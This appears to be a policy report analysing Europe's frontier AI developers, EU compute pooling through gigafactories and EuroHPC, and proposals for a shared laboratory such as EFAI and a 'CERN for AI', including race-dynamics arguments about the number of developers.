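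*欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives Snabe's figures for notable AI models produced in 2025: 59 in the United States, 35 in China and only two in Europe, including the UK. Snabe wants Europe to concentrate on AI for industry, where it has engineering knowledge and good data, although he also recommends developing European language models. Von der Leyen had said something similar in September: "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology". *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift from 2025, when she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. If she means it, 15% is mainly a target for using AI, and a frontier developer would be welcome but not necessary.

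### Can efficient training and open models make up the difference?

A smaller developer may not need as much computing power as the leaders if it can learn from them. Better methods get the same results from fewer operations, and anyone can learn from open models which methods work. Soofi S and Prelude both followed published designs, so their developers didn't have to test every choice themselves.

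The best-known example is DeepSeek's V3, which competed with the best American models of its time. In December 2024, the Chinese company reported that it had trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost less than €6 million at €2 an hour. That figure is still low, though it leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

Extra computing power can also improve a model less than expected. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI lacked the improved methods other laboratories had. If so, a European developer with better methods could beat a competitor with several times its computing power.

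Some evidence from 2026 supports this. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6–7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases about 2.4 times in that period. Chinese developers have stayed this close despite American restrictions on the chips they can buy. Mistral's Large 4, trained with perhaps 4% of the compute used for Grok 4, is competitive with the Chinese models at coding.

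Broader tests are less encouraging. On the Artificial Analysis index in section 4, even the best Chinese open-weight models score little more than half as high as Claude Opus 5.5, and Large 4 scores less than half as high, so the delay in cybersecurity may be unusually short. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are also poor guides to what a small European team could do, because they have large staffs and Alibaba also has a huge cloud business.

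More efficient methods also help the leading developers, who can use every method that smaller developers publish, keep their own best ones secret, and apply both to far more chips. Finding new methods takes computing power too, because researchers have to test them, and AI agents now do a growing share of that work. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A laboratory that can't afford as many agents will probably find improvements more slowly, however good its researchers are.

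A well-run European developer could plausibly stay within a year of the leaders in particular skills, such as coding, and that would be enough for many customers. No evidence from 2026 shows a developer matching the leaders in all skills with a small fraction of their computing power. Staying this close also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models and methods. If they stopped, Mistral could still train its own models but would have to pay for many more experiments itself.

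## Does EU pooling reduce or increase the number of independent developers?

EU pooling has so far made little difference to the number of independent frontier developers in Europe. It has helped several groups train small and mid-sized models, and it may have added one attempt at a frontier model, EUROPA. No developer is known to have given up because of it. But no gigafactory has opened yet, so governments have not bought any computing time there, and the effects most likely to reduce the number of developers have had little time to appear.

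### Who was trying in 2023, and who is trying now?

The end of 2023 is a useful baseline because the EU had only just opened its supercomputers to AI start-ups. The table uses the tests from section 1, under which a developer counts as independent if it trains its own general-purpose models, decides what to release and could keep training after losing any one backer. "Small" here means up to about 35 billion parameters.

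| Developer | End of 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Frontier attempt, independent | Frontier attempt, independent |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | Frontier attempt, independent | Specialised models, merging into Cohere |
| Domyn (Italy), leader of EUROPA | No general-purpose model yet | Frontier attempt, independent |
| Fraunhofer IAIS (Germany), technical leader of Soofi | Small models, dependent on grants | Small models, dependent on grants |
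| Silo AI (Finland) | Small models, dependent on public computers | Owned by AMD, helps lead OpenEuroLLM |
| OpenEuroLLM | Didn't exist | Small models, dependent on EU support |
| EuroLLM | No model yet | Small models, dependent on EU computing time |
| Tilde (Latvia) | No large language model yet | One small model, dependent on EU computing time |

The totals are the same at both dates:

| | End of 2023 | December 2026 |
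|---|---|---|
| Frontier attempts | 2 | 2 |
| Independent organisations | 2 | 2 |
| Developers near the frontier | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a matter of judgement. Mistral's best open model at the end of 2023, Mixtral, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was a year old and well behind GPT-4. Mistral is in a similar position today, close to the best open models and far behind the best closed ones. Under a looser standard, there would be one developer near the frontier at both dates.

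The list of small-model developers is incomplete because universities and public research centres in several other countries have also trained models. Nearly all the growth since 2023 has been in this group, and nearly all of it relies on public money.

AMI Labs in Paris raised over $1 billion in its first funding round, according to the German innovation agency SPRIND (2026). It is difficult to compare with language model developers because it is working on "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves. Including it would raise the number of attempts to three.

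The totals are unchanged because Aleph Alpha left and Domyn joined. Aleph Alpha stopped competing at the frontier in September 2024, five months before the Commission announced the gigafactories, so that programme can't have caused its exit. Low revenue is a more likely reason. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, puts Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue at less than €1 million, compared with Cohere's annual recurring revenue of $240 million in 2026.

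### Has cheap computing created new developers?

If cheap computing creates developers, organisations that have never trained a large model should start doing so once they get access. Tilde and the university groups behind EuroLLM both did this.

Developers should also keep training models after their computing hours run out, but there is less evidence that they do. Multiverse Computing planned to use its prize from the EU's 2024 competition to train a language model from scratch, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. The company is now better known for compressing models than for training them.

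Sharing a machine also makes computing cheaper for governments. Bull is building the LUMI-AI supercomputer in Finland for €388 million, and EuroHPC and six countries are sharing the cost (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). If the EU pays half, the most it can, the six countries will pay an average of €32 million each. A small country can therefore give its developers a share of a machine it would probably never buy alone.

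EUROPA is the most demanding test of whether this helps at a larger scale. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes the consortium's engineering tests on JUPITER. The test model has 952 billion parameters, with about 33 billion active for each token.

JUPITER's designers built it for many kinds of science. Each AI chip's connection to other nodes is 36 times slower than its link to the ordinary processor beside it, which is a problem for a model spread over hundreds of chips. The consortium's software at first processed only 90 tokens per second on each chip, but reached about 1,300 after the team cut traffic between chips and moved some data into the processors' memory.

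That speed makes it possible to estimate what EUROPA can train. If its prize is worth 1,000 of these chips for a year, as section 3 assumed, it can process about 41 trillion tokens, compared with fewer than 3 trillion at the original speed. For the test model, the standard formula gives:

6 × 32.8 billion × 41 trillion ≈ 8 × 10^24 operations

This is less than half the estimate for Mistral's Large 4 and under 2% of the estimate for Grok 4. The EU's hours are therefore enough to train a very large model on a lot of text, but not enough to match a frontier training run.

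The consortium also contributed improvements to PyTorch and TorchTitan, the free software it used, so other developers on JUPITER can now avoid some of the same problems. Developers can get this benefit of sharing a machine without merging.

Computing may not be the main obstacle. *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) quotes five researchers, one of whom, Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, thinks capital, entrepreneurship and regulation matter more. Aleph Alpha's history supports him. Free computing would have lowered the company's costs, but it would still have needed customers to pay for its staff and next model.

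### Do new consortia and new sites add developers?

A new consortium adds an independent developer only if it can continue after the grant ends. OpenEuroLLM can't yet. Without the grant, its members would go back to their own universities, companies and computing centres, and some would stop training large models. EUROPA is in a stronger position because an existing company leads it, but that also means the EU didn't create its main developer.

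If spreading supercomputers among countries created developers, those developers should appear near the machines. Domyn is the best example of this, having trained its first model on Leonardo with CINECA's help. Most other cases suggest that distance matters little. Tilde is in Latvia and won computing time on supercomputers in Finland and Italy. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes how Thomas van Osch works from an office in Amsterdam on training runs across several of Europe's supercomputers.

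A gigafactory in Portugal or the Czech Republic is unlikely to produce a Portuguese or Czech frontier developer by itself, because the best-funded users can rent its chips from anywhere.

### Is the EU programme absorbing national budgets?

As of December 2026, neither France nor Germany appears to have cancelled or shrunk its own model projects and cited the gigafactories as a reason. Governments would be doing this if matching contributions were displacing national laboratories, but neither country has had to pay a matching contribution yet.

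Germany has instead started new programmes. SPRIND chose ten teams for its Next Frontier AI competition in July 2026, two weeks before the gigafactory tender opened. In October, two federal ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for robots and industrial plants, according to n-tv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026). The expected investment was between €100 million and €1 billion.

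Soofi is the developer most likely to disappear, since its larger models had no secure funding in September. But Germany's matching contributions are unlikely to be the cause, because the economics ministry's whole grant to Soofi was only a tenth of what Germany would owe for a first-phase gigafactory.

The end of another EU programme may explain more. According to DFKI's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, the economics ministry supported the project and the EU's pandemic recovery fund, NextGenerationEU, financed it. Countries had to meet their targets under that fund's main programme by the end of August 2026. The ministry also channelled the grant through 8ra, which heise describes as an initiative of twelve EU countries. So Germany's national model was partly a result of European pooling.

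The second phase will be a much better test. Across both phases, matching could cost Germany up to €1 billion, 50 times the Soofi grant, and France up to €500 million, for one site each. If a finance ministry then says it has already paid for AI, a national laboratory could easily miss out on funding.

### Has pooling merged rivals or shut out the losers?

A merger effect would show up as companies joining an EU consortium and then dropping their own models. Domyn has kept developing its own, releasing Domyn Edge in October 2026 while preparing EUROPA. Aleph Alpha and Silo AI are both in OpenEuroLLM, but they had stopped being independent contenders before it began, Aleph Alpha because it changed strategy and Silo AI because AMD bought it in 2024.

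The mergers that have removed European developers were commercial. The German and Canadian governments supported Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, but the EU's computing programmes had no visible part in it. CFi.CN noted that the merger still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed the agreement in September.

Giving the whole prize to one winner could also reduce the number of independent developers by discouraging the losers. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge could have this effect because it had a single winner and, under the rules CINECA published, allowed only two months for applications.

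The damage was probably small, because nearly all of EuroHPC's capacity remains available to others, and OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM both have large grants of their own. But the losing bidders are still anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether any of them gave up. Even without scores, a list of applicants would help answer this question more than any estimate of computing power.

Losing could also hurt a company with investors, who may ask why the Commission preferred Domyn.

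### Do the same people build Soofi and EUROPA?

The same two Fraunhofer institutes work on both projects, but it is unclear how many people work on both. If the projects share one team, they add less to Europe's expertise than they would with separate teams.

According to Soofi's published staff list, all three technical leads, Mehdi Ali, Michael Fromm and Max Lübbering, work at Fraunhofer IAIS. So do five of the eleven core team members that Droste and colleagues list. Fraunhofer IIS focuses on post-training and evaluation, which means turning a trained base model into a useful assistant and testing it, according to its *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*.

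EUROPA's technical report lists the consortium as its author and names no individuals. Some overlap with the Soofi S team is likely, since few people in Germany have trained a large model from scratch and many of them work at Fraunhofer IAIS. The timing would also allow it, because Soofi S finished training about five weeks before the Commission chose EUROPA.

Soofi, however, used Nvidia's Megatron-Bridge for training, while EUROPA uses TorchTitan. This difference suggests separate teams, but only weakly, because Domyn may have made the choice and engineers can learn a new system.

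Fraunhofer IAIS was training models before either project existed. It had helped lead OpenGPT-X, an earlier project with federal funding, and later announced a plan with AI Sweden to train a family of open models from scratch, led by Nicolas Flores-Herr, who now advises Soofi (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2024). The institute has pursued much the same aim under successive grants, so counting each project as a new developer would overstate the number of independent developers in Europe.

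None of this changes the number of frontier attempts, because Soofi isn't one. But if Soofi ends and its engineers work only on EUROPA, a European project will have replaced a national one without a formal merger.

### What would private money have paid for anyway?

Domyn's EU support is small compared with its other resources, and its plans are older than that support, as we would expect if companies can raise enough money themselves.

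In August 2026, Domyn raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reports that the money is for Colosseum, Domyn's supercomputer in southern Italy, with close to 6,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Their combined 16-bit speed equals that of about 14,000 H100s, 14 times the estimate for EUROPA's prize. The prize is worth about 2% of the money Domyn raised. Domyn had announced the machine in early 2025, a year before the competition opened.

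The EU award may still have helped secure the financing, which came two months later. A lender might well see the Commission's approval as a good sign, but there is no public evidence that it was decisive.

Debt also makes Domyn's independence less secure than Mistral's. Domyn can probably survive without the EU, but it may still depend on its lenders. At an illustrative interest rate of 8%, $1 billion of debt costs $80 million a year. Trade reports put Domyn's recurring revenue in the tens of millions, although it is aiming for €1 billion within three years. It could rent out chips to cover the gap, but would then have fewer for its own models.

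Mistral pays for its own computing, and there is no sign that it would have been smaller without EuroHPC.

Without EU pooling, Europe would therefore very likely still have both independent organisations. It might have one frontier attempt instead of two, because Domyn might have kept to smaller models for banks and governments. EU pooling probably added at most one frontier attempt, and no developer near the frontier.

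### Would Germany have funded its own laboratory?

Because nobody can observe a Germany without an EU programme, the best evidence is what German governments decided before the EU offered much computing for AI, and how they have used their own money since.

In January 2023 the German AI Association, which now coordinates Soofi, published a feasibility study for a national centre to train large AI models. It put the cost of computing at roughly €400 million. The federal government didn't build the centre, even though the Commission only opened EuroHPC's machines to AI start-ups eight months after the study. But Germany had already agreed to host JUPITER, so officials could argue that a large machine was on its way.

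The German government could also have found the money for a laboratory if it had wanted one, with or without a gigafactory. In 2025 it created a €500 billion special fund for infrastructure and climate protection. A €1 billion laboratory would have cost 0.2% of that.

When Germany funds laboratories through SPRIND's competition, it divides the money among several teams. Each of the ten teams gets up to €3 million. A jury will then give up to six of them another €8 million each, and up to three finalists another €15.5 million each. A finalist could therefore receive €26.5 million in all, which at €2 per GPU-hour would pay for about 4% of the compute needed to repeat Grok 4's training.

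SPRIND required every team to propose at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as the amount of data or energy a system needs, rather than try to repeat Grok 4. Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's competitions, argues that copying what the leading laboratories did five years ago would leave Europe five years behind. That is a reasonable bet for an agency with €125 million, though it means most of the teams won't produce a general-purpose language model soon.

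Only three of the ten teams are German. The others come from Britain, France, Switzerland and Italy, so even Germany's national programme mostly backs foreign laboratories. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) promises to help three winners raise up to €1 billion each in autumn 2028. If that works, it could add more independent developers than EuroHPC has.

German experts don't all support a national frontier laboratory either. Glauner would put less emphasis on ever larger language models and more on efficient models for industry. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich warns that frontier language models need far more resources than other kinds of AI, both to train and to run securely. Both gave their views before the Nvidia announcement, which followed the same industrial approach.

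Private German money has gone abroad too. The Schwarz Group, which first backed Aleph Alpha, is now investing billions in Cohere, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026). The group was therefore willing to spend heavily on a large model developer, but preferred one that already had customers.

This evidence suggests perhaps a one-in-ten chance that Germany would have funded its own frontier laboratory without the EU programme. It is much more likely that Germany would have subsidised a national data centre, because the coalition would have needed another way to keep its promise of 100,000 AI chips.

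### What do Airbus and Gaia-X suggest?

Airbus is the best-known case of European countries pooling an industry. In the 1960s France, Britain and West Germany had separate airliner programmes, and none could compete with Boeing across the market. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build the A300 together and created Airbus the following year. Spain joined in 1971, and Britain became a full partner in 1979.

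Most of the separate programmes failed. Only one airline bought France's Mercure, and West Germany built fewer than 20 of its VFW 614 jets. Airbus reduced the number of European attempts and produced the only success, much like the merger of struggling laboratories in section 1.

Some of this applies to AI. Frontier models also have very high fixed costs and strong American competitors, and a newcomer may need years of support before it makes money. Airbus didn't win more orders than Boeing in any year until 1999. Governments that expect EUROPA or Mistral to catch up within one budget period are probably too optimistic.

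Airbus built versions of the A300 for more than 30 years, while a leading AI model can fall behind within months. Airbus could also make wings in Britain and fuselage sections in Germany, then join them in Toulouse. AI teams can divide data collection and testing in a similar way, but someone has to control the main training run and quickly decide what to do when it goes wrong.

The bigger difference is that the Airbus partners decided together what to build, while gigafactory customers share computing time and each build their own model. There is therefore little reason to expect the gigafactories to reduce the number of developers the way Airbus reduced the number of aircraft makers.

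Gaia-X is closer to what the EU is doing now. Germany and France presented it in 2020 as a way to make Europe less dependent on foreign cloud companies. It developed common rules and labels for cloud services and data sharing, while its members continued to run their own businesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined. Scaleway, which now leads the AION gigafactory group, left in 2021 because it objected to their influence.

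Gaia-X didn't merge Europe's cloud companies or create a large new one. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, and then levelled off. Gaia-X probably didn't cause the fall, which began before the project existed, but didn't reverse it.

The gigafactories resemble Gaia-X in keeping developers separate and letting American companies take part, in this case as anchor customers. But Gaia-X mainly offered standards, which don't give companies any income. The gigafactories come with public purchases, and some of that money could reach European developers whose models the sites offer.

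## Should Europe build one shared laboratory instead?

Europe is now building a shared laboratory that will work alongside Mistral and the other developers rather than replace them. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. Merging Europe's developers into one laboratory would be a much bigger step, and none of the main proposals includes it.

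### What will EFAI have?

EFAI is a non-profit laboratory that starts with more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private founders, including Schwarz Digits and AMD, have promised €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, also for five years.

That would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. Germany's half of JUPITER provides about 105 million hours a year, so the seven countries will have to take a lot of computing time from their scientists or use machines that haven't opened yet. If the chips are as fast as H100s, repeating Grok 4's training would use all of EFAI's hours for three and a half years.

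The computing hours are much better suited to many medium-sized experiments. EFAI could repeat the Soofi S training run about 200 times a year, even on chips half as fast as those used for the original.

This fits the laboratory's purpose. The founders want it to go beyond large language models and do research that is too long-term for venture capital but needs more computing and engineering than universities have. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) listed the early priorities of what appears to be the same project under an earlier name. They included reinforcement learning, AI that carries out tasks by itself, AI for robots and other machines, and world models.

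If the €1 billion has to last five years, EFAI has about €200 million a year in cash. Half of that would pay for 400 staff at €250,000 each. That is a serious laboratory, but it couldn't match the bonuses Altman said Meta had offered.

EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body that three or more EU countries can set up with the Commission's approval. Member states together hold most of the votes, however much the other members pay. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

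### What do people mean by a "CERN for AI"?

People use "CERN for AI" to mean at least three things: shared computers, a network of researchers, and a single laboratory that builds its own models.

CERN itself is closer to the first. It runs particle accelerators near Geneva for its member states, and separate teams of physicists use them. Two of these, ATLAS and CMS, built rival detectors on the same accelerator, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012. The teams resemble the two companies in section 1 that take turns on one computer. Von der Leyen's comparison of the gigafactories with CERN was therefore reasonable, although it disappointed people who wanted a laboratory.

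The second meaning is older. CLAIRE's *FAQ* calls for a confederation of European AI laboratories, with centres across the continent and a new central facility as their hub. The Commission took up the network but left out the central facility. Von der Leyen had promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. The Commission intends to keep that promise through the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), according to *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, from the news service Science|Business.

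RAISE is a virtual institute that links existing research centres. Its pilot phase began in November 2025 with €107 million in research grants. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* adds that another €600 million from the EU's research budget will give scientists access to gigafactories. At €2 an hour, that would buy 300 million hours of computing time, or three years of EFAI's allocation. In August 2026, RAISE was still in its pilot phase and recruiting scientists for its advisory board, according to era.gv.at's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The Commission wants to expand it under the next EU budget.

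The most detailed plan for a single institution is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. The institution would do basic research on making AI reliable, scale up the best ideas into advanced general-purpose systems, and develop applications and hardware.

Part of the laboratory would work like ARPA, the American agency that funded the early internet. Programme directors would have wide freedom to pay outside teams at universities and companies. Other researchers would work in-house, where the laboratory could protect sensitive work and combine results quickly.

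Member countries would keep final control through a board of representatives. Two boards of independent experts would advise them, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The first members would be countries from the EU and the European Economic Area, and research partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

| | CFG's plan | RAISE | EFAI |
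|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | €107 million, plus €600 million for gigafactory access | More than €1 billion to start |
| Legal form | Joint Undertaking, like EuroHPC | Virtual institute | European Digital Infrastructure Consortium |
| Computing | Enough to compete with leading developers | Existing machines, later gigafactories | 100 million GPU hours a year on public machines |
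| Research | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | AI for science, and the science of AI | Long-term research beyond language models |
| Existing developers | Carry on, and can take part | Carry on | Carry on |

The plans also differ on releasing models. EFAI promises open science, which suggests it will publish most of its work. CFG expects some income from licensing technology and wants to protect sensitive parts of it, so its institution wouldn't publish everything. RAISE mainly supports researchers in other organisations, who would presumably decide for themselves what to release.

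CFG proposed a budget of €10–12 billion a year for the laboratory. That is at least 25 times the value of EFAI's cash and computing, which are together worth about €400 million a year if an hour of computing costs €2. CFG made its estimate in 2024, and the proposed budget might no longer be enough. A year of it would now cover about four months of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure.

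### The case for one laboratory

Supporters of a shared laboratory argue that Europe has the people and the money but spreads them too thinly. A frontier training run has a minimum size, and five teams that each have a fifth of the necessary chips can't carry one out. Petropoulos and colleagues think the EU's AI Factories are useful for start-ups and universities but lack the scale, concentration and research strategy to reach the frontier.

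They also expect a large laboratory to attract researchers who would otherwise move to the United States. These researchers may prefer one place with enough chips and experienced colleagues to a university grant. Pataki and Reddel add in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up becomes more expensive the longer Europe waits.

Safety is central to CFG's case. Nobody knows how to make much more powerful systems reliable, and a public institution could work on that even when doing so delays a product. It could also apply one set of safety rules to all its research. In the blog post *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert defends CFG's plan and wants Europe to put its available brain power into advancing safely.

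Some scientists think the Commission has avoided the question. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, calls for a real pan-European research centre and argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short. In October, 59 entrepreneurs, scientists and other leaders signed The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), an open letter to EU leaders. One of its five priorities is "Flagship Institutions for European Talent". The signatories warned that anything left out of the 2028–2034 budget won't exist before 2035.

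### The cases for national champions and for several developers

People who prefer national champions think a company can move faster than a group of governments and learn more from customers. Mistral released its first model five months after its founding, which is about as long as EFAI will need to get from its launch to its first day of work. Mistral also learns from its customers which improvements people will pay for, whereas a research laboratory has to guess.

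Responsibility is also somewhat clearer with a company than with EFAI. EFAI will have its own legal identity and would have to answer for its models too, but if one of them went badly wrong, seven governments and the Commission could each blame the others.

People who favour several developers over one shared laboratory don't want Europe to depend on one director and one research plan. *An initiative that defines our future*, the web page of the Next Frontier AI competition, promises to back a range of teams and "paradigms", meaning fundamentally different approaches to AI. If one team fails, suffers a security breach or accepts a foreign takeover, the others remain. Competition also gives customers a choice and keeps prices down.

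The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) takes a similar approach to computing. The forum represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs and wants gigafactories to give priority to European start-ups, small firms and research institutions. That would spread computing time over many users, which would help new companies but make a very large training run harder.

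Whether one big laboratory has better odds than several small ones depends on the kind of research. Suppose five independent teams each have a 10% chance of finding a better method. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

A single laboratory with all the small teams' money would need a better than 41% chance of success to be worth choosing, which seems unlikely for a risky new idea. For a conventional frontier model, each small team might have only a 2% chance, because none can afford the training run. The chance that at least one of them succeeds would then be about 10%, which one well-funded laboratory could easily beat. So pooling makes more sense for very large language models than for the long-term research that EFAI is planning.

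### The case for using other people's models

Sceptics doubt that any of these laboratories needs to compete at the frontier. American and Chinese developers already spend far more than Europe can, and anyone can download good open-weight models. Europe may gain more from hospitals and factories using those models well than from training a slightly worse one. Petropoulos and colleagues report that European companies are 40% to 70% behind American ones in adopting AI. They see this as a reason to build European models that companies trust, but it is at least as good a reason to spend the money on adoption.

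Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre CSC, had a more limited objection. In Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), he recommended making the most of EuroHPC "instead of reinventing the wheel".

The usual reply is that a model's developer can withdraw it or stop publishing new ones. In October, Mistral's Arthur Mensch warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). The chief executive of DeepL, a German translation company, said, "We need our own models." Both men sell AI models, so they have an interest in this answer, but the suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed that withdrawal is a real risk.

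### Would fewer developers make restraint easier?

Some people want fewer frontier developers for safety reasons, whoever owns them. Their argument has four steps:

1. A developer that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to competitors that don't wait.
2. The loss is larger when competitors are close behind, so each additional developer near the frontier makes waiting more expensive.
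3. Developers could agree to wait together, but a single one that refuses or cheats can ruin the agreement.
4. Somebody has to check that they all comply. Each additional developer means more data centres and staff to inspect, and sometimes another government that has to let the inspectors in.

Suppose ten developers agree to a pause, and each has a 95% chance of keeping to it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten comply is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Adding one European developer lowers the chance that everyone complies to 57%, and adding a twelfth developer lowers it to 54%.

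Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. They found that adding teams can increase the risk of disaster, especially when taking risks contributes more to winning than skill does. Hostility between the teams also increases the risk.

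A joint European laboratory only helps with this problem if other developers close or merge into it. If EFAI or a larger successor reached the frontier while Mistral carried on, the race would have one more competitor. Governments can't simply merge the existing companies, because private investors own Mistral and Domyn.

A merger could even intensify the race, which depends more on how many developers catch up with the leaders than on how many try. Developers as far behind as Europe's put little pressure on the leaders, but if several of them merged and the combined developer caught up, the leaders would have a new competitor.

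Supporters of a public laboratory could reply that it would be unusually careful in the AI race, because it would have no shareholders expecting a return and its members could write testing requirements into its statutes. But governments have their own reasons to race. EFAI's founders want to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, and a minister who has spent billions on catching up would find it hard to hold back a finished model while American companies released theirs.

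An extra developer would also be easier to inspect in Paris than in a country without rules like the AI Act, which all developers in the EU have to follow. Shared computers could make large training runs easier to detect without merging any developers. A gigafactory's operator knows which customer has booked tens of thousands of chips for three months, and could report that to a regulator if the law required it. Those reports wouldn't cover Mistral's own data centres.

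EFAI's commitment to open science may affect the race more than its effect on the number of competitors does. If EFAI publishes a better training method, every developer can use it, including those that haven't agreed to any restraint. But openness also lets outsiders find mistakes, as they did with Soofi's training data. A laboratory could get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing its safety research and withholding methods that mainly make models more powerful.

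The race argument is therefore a reason to be careful about funding another frontier developer, whether national or shared. It favours one joint laboratory over several national ones only if the national ones would otherwise reach the frontier, and so far none has.

### Could governments run a laboratory together?

The first worry is speed. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* expected France, Germany and the Commission to launch their joint initiative in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project, it launched at least eight months late and will start work about 15 months after the expected launch. At fivefold growth a year, the leaders' training compute increases more than sevenfold in those 15 months.

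CFG proposes that member countries set the budget and mission while programme directors choose the research. That could work well if governments accept it. Governments have already made the slowest decisions for EFAI, such as who takes part and what legal form to use, so the delay so far doesn't prove that daily research will be slow. A request for a much larger budget would be a harder test, because all the members would have to find the money at once.

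Members may also demand a share of the work. The European Space Agency awards contracts to each country's industry roughly in proportion to what the country pays. A training run is harder to divide among countries than the work of building an Airbus. If EFAI spread its hours evenly over one machine in each of the seven countries, it would have only about 1,600 chips at each.

One compromise is to keep large training runs on one machine while teams elsewhere, such as in Warsaw or Helsinki, collect data, test models or develop applications. CFG's plan allows for this, since its directors would fund outside teams wherever they found good ones. EFAI could start with separate machines, because medium-sized experiments don't need 10,000 connected chips.

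Private investors, who put €3 billion into Mistral in September, have a different complaint. A publicly supported laboratory could now hire the same engineers and give its models away. EFAI's founders answer that they will fund only research that venture capital can't support alone, and that the laboratory should produce new companies. Money for non-profit research also raises fewer state aid problems than a grant to Mistral.

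This answer is fairly convincing for language models but less so for world models. AMI Labs, which is working on world models, has already raised about as much money as EFAI has at its start. If EFAI follows the priorities that Bertuzzi listed, it could compete more directly with AMI Labs than with Mistral.

EFAI's private partners also have competing interests. The Schwarz Group is a major investor in Cohere, and AMD owns Silo AI. Both could gain from open research, but neither has much reason to help EFAI build a product that competes with Cohere or Silo AI. The member states' majority of votes gives some protection against this, but it would be more useful alongside a clear rule on who may delay or block a release.

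### What do France, Germany and Mistral want?

France supports both a shared laboratory and its national champion, Mistral. It helped to found EFAI, and the presidency stressed in its announcement that Europe must keep supporting its existing companies and start-ups. France can easily support both while EFAI does early research, but this would become harder if the laboratory asked for enough money to train a frontier language model, because France would then be paying for a competitor to Mistral.

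Germany is also a founder and endorsed the same plan. EFAI suits German policy quite well because its work includes research on robots and machines, and Schwarz Digits is a private partner. Like France, Germany will keep supporting other developers, including Cohere and the teams in SPRIND's competition.

Mensch wants Europe to keep developing frontier models. His warning about leftovers could support a shared laboratory, more government contracts for Mistral, or both. Mistral is also working more closely with large companies. At the Paris summit where EFAI launched, Mistral, Airbus and BMW were among eight European groups that agreed to cooperate on AI. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reports that their projects could yield up to €150 billion a year. That figure is an estimate of the projects' potential value, not a commitment to pay for Mistral's next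 model.
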